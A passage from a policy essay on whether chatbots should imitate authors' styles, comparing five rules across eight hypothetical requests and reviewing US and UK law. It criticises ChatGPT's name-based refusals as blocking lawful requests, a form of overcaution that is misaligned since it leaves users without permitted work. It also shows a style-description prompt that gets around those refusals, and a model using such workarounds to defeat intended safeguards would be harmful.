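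The refusals also block the wrong kind of output if they are meant to prevent infringement claims. Under US law, copying an author's exact style is usually legal if the characters and plot are new, although The Next Web argues that ChatGPT avoids copyright trouble by withholding the "exact style" and offering only the general feeling. Judge Stein thought a jury could find that a plot summary and an outline for a sequel infringed, and ChatGPT could produce both without imitating any of George R.R. Martin's sentences. The refusals make more sense as a response to market dilution claims, because authors who make those claims can use close imitations of their style as evidence of harm.

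### Asking without the name

Keverenge found Reddit users who write with ChatGPT complaining that the change had disrupted how they work and that ChatGPT was rejecting their custom prompts.

Hajdari points out that they might still get what they want by describing the style and leaving out the name. Someone who knew Ashdown's books could write this:

> Write about my divorce in short, flat sentences. Put in an exact number wherever one will fit. If you mention the weather, give the day of the week. End on a joke that nobody laughs at. Set it in a drab workplace in a small town.

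A good model could produce something close to the swimming-baths text from those instructions. ChatGPT's refusals help users describe the style, because they tend to list the author's qualities. The Steinbeck refusal included "stark naturalism, economic hardship, vivid rural landscapes, social inequality", which a user could paste into a new prompt.

However, the list is a poor substitute for knowing the books. Many writers who are nothing like Steinbeck have described poor farmers in a vivid landscape, and "creeping dread" fits many horror novels. A similar list for Ashdown might include dry humour and provincial settings but leave out the exact numbers. The refusals are therefore most inconvenient for users who like an author but can't say what the author does, since anyone planning to sell fifty imitation Ashdown books would presumably find out.

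OpenAI could close this gap only by having ChatGPT recognise a style from its description. The Model Spec supports this in principle, since it treats disguised forbidden content the same as forbidden content supplied openly. But nothing in the prompt above belongs to Ashdown alone, and the user may never have heard of her. A model that refused the prompt would also have to refuse an office worker who wanted a short, dry story about a divorce.

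## Which rule should a model follow?

A company that wanted a clearer rule than ChatGPT's could choose from five. Its model could:

1. refuse to imitate living authors whom the user names (the living-author rule);
2. refuse to imitate any named author whose books are still in copyright (the copyright rule);
3. imitate anybody's style, but compare the result with the author's books before showing it (the output check);
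4. imitate anybody's style unless the user means to deceive people or replace the author's work (the purpose rule);
5. imitate only authors who have consented, normally through a licence (the consent rule).

### Eight requests

Suppose a chatbot receives these requests:

- A man wants a birthday poem for his mother in the manner of a living poet she loves.
- A teacher wants a paragraph about a school canteen in Hemingway's style, for her class to take apart.
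- A comedian wants a parody of Marit Ashdown in which Connie Pask weighs the guests at a wedding and writes down the wrong figures.
- Ashdown wants a rough draft of a scene for her next Connie Pask novel, in her own style.
- An office worker wants a story in short, flat sentences with exact numbers and a late joke, and names no author.
- A fan who can't wait for that next novel wants its first chapter now.
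- A student pastes in a page of *The Weighbridge* and wants it reworded so that nobody can tell where it came from.
- A bookseller wants a short novel in Ashdown's style to sell under her name.

The first five requests would do little harm, although an author who objects to every imitation would object to the birthday poem too. The fan's chapter takes Ashdown's heroine and plot, much like the sequel outline that Judge Stein thought a jury could find infringing. The student is doing what Salinger's biographer did, but in order to hide the copying, and the bookseller's customers would be paying for a fake. A good rule would allow the first five and stop the last three, though writers of fan fiction might disagree about the chapter.

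| Request | Living-author rule | Copyright rule | Output check | Purpose rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday poem | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse without the poet's consent |
| Hemingway exercise | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse without his estate's consent |
| Parody with Connie | Refuse | Refuse | May block it | Allow | Refuse without Ashdown's consent |
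| Ashdown's own scene | Refuse | Refuse | May block it | Allow | Allow, if she can prove who she is |
| Style without a name | Allow | Allow | Allow, with no author to check against | Allow | Allow |
| Next Connie Pask chapter | Refuse | Refuse | Block, if the check covers plot and characters | Unclear | Refuse without Ashdown's consent |
| Reworded page | Allow | Allow | Block, if the check covers paraphrase | Refuse, if the student admits the aim | Allow, unless the model recognises the page |
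| Novel under her name | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse, if the bookseller admits the aim | Refuse without Ashdown's consent |

### Refusing by name

ChatGPT followed the living-author rule in the July audit that The Next Web describes. The rule is the easiest to apply, because the model only has to recognise a name. It also partly addresses authors' complaints about identity, since users can't get a living writer's style by naming her. But it gives the wrong result for the poem, the parody and Ashdown's own scene, because it applies regardless of who is asking or why.

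An author's death is an awkward cutoff for protecting their style. If Ashdown died tonight, a model could imitate her for anyone tomorrow, while her family still depended on royalties from books with decades of copyright left. The copyright rule, which ChatGPT seemed to be applying when it refused to imitate Agatha Christie, would protect the family. However, copyright applies to individual books, and one author's books can have different terms. In the United States, Hemingway's *A Farewell to Arms* (1929) is free for anyone to use, but *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) stays in copyright until the end of 2047. In Canada, everything he published in his lifetime has been free since 2012. To apply the rule properly, a model would have to ask the teacher which of Hemingway's books she wanted it to imitate and which country her school was in, even though copyright law generally doesn't protect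 his style.

Users can get around both rules by rephrasing a prompt, as Chakrabarty and colleagues concede, though they favour refusals of this kind. Neither rule would apply to a user who pasted in twenty samples of Ashdown's prose without saying whose they were, or to the student, who never mentions her.

A model can refuse to imitate only the authors it recognises. It will recognise Stephen King but may well miss Ashdown, even though Judge Chhabria expected famous authors to suffer least from AI competition. The gap in protection is smaller than it looks, because a model trained on little of a writer's work can't imitate her very well unless the user supplies samples.

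### Checking the text

The output check is closest to American copyright law because it tests for protected expression, not style. It would allow the poem and the Hemingway exercise but not the fan's chapter.

Many chatbots already filter out copied text, but a filter that checks only wording would be too weak here. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared their fine-tuned imitations with the authors' own passages and got ROUGE-L scores between 0.16 and 0.23, which they took as a sign of minimal overlap. The officialese text, which paraphrases the opening of *The Weighbridge* sentence by sentence, scored 0.17 against it, so a filter that passed their imitations would also pass this paraphrase.

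To catch the fan's chapter, the company would need a list of each book's characters and main events, like those in CopyBench. It would also need someone to review doubtful cases, since CopyBench's automatic check often reported events that weren't there. Finally, it would need lawful copies of the books. Publishers might supply them, as music and film companies already do for YouTube's matching system, but some authors would be unhappy to have their novels on another AI company's servers for any reason.

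A company could catch the student more easily than the table suggests by running the search on the prompt instead of the answer. The reworded page may share no three words in a row with Ashdown's, but the prompt contains Ashdown's page word for word. A match alone shouldn't lead to a refusal, because people have good reasons to want a page in simpler English or another language. A match together with a request to hide the source could justify one.

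The check could also block the comedian and Ashdown herself, since both need Connie. It would pass the bookseller's novel if the plot was new, because a forgery in Ashdown's style can be written without copying any of her lines. Authors who mainly object to the loss of income or of a distinctive voice would get very little from this rule.

### Asking what the text is for

Several organisations judge imitation by its purpose, but they disagree about which purposes are bad. Google's policy forbids impersonation meant to deceive. Adobe has proposed a federal law, the FAIR Act, that would let artists sue over the intentional use of AI to imitate their personal style or likeness for commercial gain. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told the U.S. Copyright Office that mimicking a creator's writing style may be an unfair or deceptive practice. It was especially concerned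 about copyright violations that deceive buyers, exploit a creator's reputation or reduce the value of her existing or future works.

Suppose someone sells a novel with "An AI imitation of Marit Ashdown" clearly printed on its cover. Google's rule would allow it, because the cover deceives nobody. Adobe's law would probably let Ashdown sue. The FTC's wording could support either answer, depending on whether lost sales are enough when no customer was deceived and no copyright was violated.

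The difficult half of the purpose rule is deciding whether a text replaces the author's work. One fan might read a generated chapter instead of buying the next novel, while another might read it to pass the time until publication and still buy the book. The model can't distinguish between them, and the fans themselves may not know whether they will buy it.

Dishonest users can easily get around the purpose rule, because a bookseller who leaves out the plan to use Ashdown's name sends the same request as an admirer. The rule still has some value, since people sometimes state their plans, and it does no harm to the teacher, the comedian or Ashdown. But it would miss accidental copying, such as one of the living poet's lines appearing in the birthday poem.

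### Asking the author

Paramveer Dhillon, who worked on the imitation experiment, told UMSI that consent is the central ethical issue. He wants enforceable arrangements for disclosure, tracing where material came from, and licences that authors can opt into or out of. If authors had to opt in, a model would refuse to imitate nearly all of them until they agreed, whereas an opt-out rule would let it imitate everyone except those who objected.

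In 2024, Microsoft offered an opt-out for pictures that let living artists ask it to limit the images its generator made in connection with their names. An opt-out is easy for the company but less convenient for Ashdown, who would have to find and write to every company with a chatbot, including new ones.

The U.S. Copyright Office has recommended licensing terms for digital replicas, which are realistic AI copies of a person's face or voice, and similar terms would suit authors well in opt-in licences. Under the recommendations, people could license a replica but never sell the right outright. Licences would last only five or ten years, and the person would have to know how the other side intended to use the replica. When the licence ended, the company could keep selling what it had already made but couldn't make more. Terms like these would meet one of the main objections to owning style,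 that a publisher could permanently take Ashdown's style away from her.

It's harder to see why a company would pay for a licence, since it doesn't need Ashdown's permission to produce short sentences and late jokes. The licence would have to offer something else, such as the use of her name in advertising, clean copies of her books for fine-tuning, or her help in correcting the results. The consent rule could work today for a product called "Write with Marit Ashdown". Applied to every conversation, it would give authors a veto that they mostly don't have under the law. It would also end most parody, because few authors would agree to be mocked.

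Two other proposals would raise money for authors without requiring models to refuse requests. In *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged the UK government to say publicly that commercial developers should obtain licences before training on copyrighted works. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam whom the committee cites, proposes a levy on companies that sell generative AI, because its output competes with human work. A levy would address the complaint about income, but it wouldn't help an author who doesn't want to be imitated.

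### What would need a new law

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also asked for protection against "in the style of" uses. Its proposal would give creators control over the commercial use of their identity, while safeguarding free expression. The committee's evidence that existing law lacks this protection came largely from musicians and photographers. Andres Guadamuz, a law lecturer at the University of Sussex, warned the committee that copyright in style would come "dangerously close to granting monopolies over artistic techniques".

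The committee noted a Danish bill that protects free expression by exempting caricature, satire, parody and pastiche unless they amount to seriously harmful misinformation. But the bill covers realistic imitations of a person's face, body or voice, and of artists' performances. It does not cover prose, so the Danish approach would not change Ashdown's position.

British ministers seem to be moving in the same direction. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* notes that the government recognises how little control people have over their image, voice or "style". The ministerial statement of 18 March (Parallel Parliament, 2026) promised a summer consultation on digital replicas and described the problem as copying someone's likeness. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) says that in May the government agreed with the committee that the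 law was out of date but offered no new legislation on licensing. The consultation still hadn't begun on 1 September, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (2026). If it covers only faces and voices, prose style may not be discussed at all.

The U.S. Copyright Office decided in 2024 not to recommend federal protection for style "at this time", and said it might reconsider if existing laws proved inadequate. The Authors Guild had suggested a narrower ban on the unauthorised use of an author's name in connection with AI-generated material. That would address the bookseller's case, but it would need careful drafting to avoid also prohibiting the man from posting his mother's poem with an honest note about whose style it imitates.

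Yi (2026), in *When Style Becomes Substance*, proposes two ways to protect the style of visual artists. The first is to treat an artist's combination of techniques like the design of a building, where copyright covers the overall arrangement of parts but not standard features like arches. This has the same problem as Sobel's theory, because a style belongs to no single work. The second is the right of publicity. A federal appeals court once let the game-show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot dressed like her and ready to turn letters, although it used neither her name nor her picture. By the same reasoning, perhaps the swimming-baths text can evoke Ashdown. As with Bette Midler's case, though, a court would have to extend the ruling from an advertisement to a story.

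Labels would need legal backing too. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that the Lords also called for robust labelling of AI-generated content, and the March statement included a promise of a taskforce on best practice. A chatbot can add a label to the end of every imitation, but the bookseller can easily delete it. A labelling duty on publishers and online shops would be harder to avoid, because they see the finished book and its cover.

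### What the model can see

In a conversation, a model can see the name in the request, any pasted text, the requested length and any stated purpose. It can recognise a well-known character and notice when a supposedly new story reproduces an existing one. That may be enough for the fan's chapter, since the fan asks for Connie Pask.

A model can't reliably detect when a sentence it has just written comes from a book, because it generates memorized lines the same way as any others. The search for copied sentences therefore has to happen outside the model. That search can run while the model is writing, but a check for a copied plot has to wait until the model has written enough to contain one.

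The model also doesn't know who the user is, what will happen to the text, or how many other people have asked for the same thing. The company may know a little more. One request for an Ashdown story looks harmless, but fifty requests for full-length Ashdown novels from one account in a week look like a business. The company should therefore limit volume by monitoring accounts, so the model doesn't have to guess.

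Fine-tuning needs a separate rule. Once somebody has trained a model on thirty of a novelist's books, the model writes like her without instructions, so the prompts may contain nothing suspicious. The company has its best chance to object earlier, when a customer uploads her complete works as training data. It could ask for proof of permission then, which Ashdown could give for her own books if she had kept the rights.

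### A bargain over training

Legal doubts about training give companies another reason to care about imitation. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that style is free to imitate and that a thousand people could read Barbara Cartland and write competing romances without infringing. But they argue that "humans read; AI systems copy", so training needs a legal justification even if the output contains nothing copied.

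They think the fair use defense is weakest when somebody fine-tunes a model on one author's books, partly because the Copyright Office has observed that fine-tuning usually narrows what a model can do and may bring it closer to the books' original purpose. Such a model is less "transformative", in the language of fair use, and more likely to replace the books it copied. They don't think the defense is perfect for a general model either, because general readers liked the prompted models' writing too.

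They therefore propose a compromise in which developers could train general models on copyrighted books in exchange for stopping the models from producing "non-parodic imitations" of individual authors. A company might then refuse to write the birthday poem, even though the poem is lawful, to protect its legal defence for training that may not be lawful.

No court has adopted this bargain, and the Justice Department's position in the New York litigation leaves little room for it. The bargain also doesn't settle whether a company has broken its side when a user gets a good Ashdown imitation by describing her style. The researchers admit that refusals are easy to get around and that training may not prevent every kind of imitation. A judge who demanded perfect refusals would be asking for something nobody can build, but accepting token refusals would give authors very little in return for their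 books.

The parody exception would also be hard to apply, because the model would have to decide whether the comedian is mocking Ashdown or weddings. Judges have found such questions difficult even when they had the whole book to read.

### The strict case and the permissive one

The best argument for strict rules is that imitations can do harm in large numbers even if each one is harmless. Good imitations are now easy to produce and hard to detect. Checking outputs or asking about purpose covers only one text at a time, so neither can catch a harm that comes from a hundred thousand. An artist told the U.S. Copyright Office that in late 2023 the top search result for the painter Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of her style, and described artists as competing with distorted versions of themselves.

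Authors would struggle to fight this themselves. The Association of Photographers told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that finding one infringing picture among an estimated 34 million new synthetic images a day is like looking for a needle in a haystack. Britain also sets no fixed sums for damages, so a claimant can spend a great deal to recover very little. A refusal does less harm, because the man who wanted a birthday poem still gets a poem. The company can also lift the refusal later if it proves unnecessary, while a novelist who has given up writing may not return to it.

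Supporters of permissive rules argue that art develops when creators build on earlier styles. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both told the U.S. Copyright Office that style should stay free for this purpose. The law professor Pamela Samuelson and colleagues added that a style which can be identified only by comparing several works is far too abstract for copyright. If a handful of companies still refuse every request to imitate a style, they in effect create the monopoly that courts and legislatures have declined to create, and the teacher who objects cannot appeal to a judge.

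Permissive rules are also better because refusals most affect people who are open about what they want. The teacher, the comedian and Ashdown all name the author because they have no reason to hide it. The bookseller can avoid a refusal by describing the style without naming the author, or by fine-tuning a freely available model that has no such rule.

The strongest argument for a strict rule is about the number of imitations a model can produce. It supports limits on bulk generation and on fine-tuning with other people's books, which would hardly affect ordinary users, but it doesn't justify refusing requests that name an author, because bulk sellers can easily leave the name out.

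A company could combine those limits with the output check and the purpose rule. The poet's admirer, the teacher, the office worker and Ashdown would get what they asked for, provided that a match with Ashdown's own characters led to human review instead of automatic refusal. The comedian's parody would need the same leniency. The model would turn down the fan's chapter as written but could offer a story about a different clerk. It would refuse the student because the pasted page identifies the source. The bookseller who says nothing about the cover would still get a novel, perhaps a chapter at a time to stay under the limit, and it would then be up to the shop that sells it, or Ashdown's lawyers, to act.
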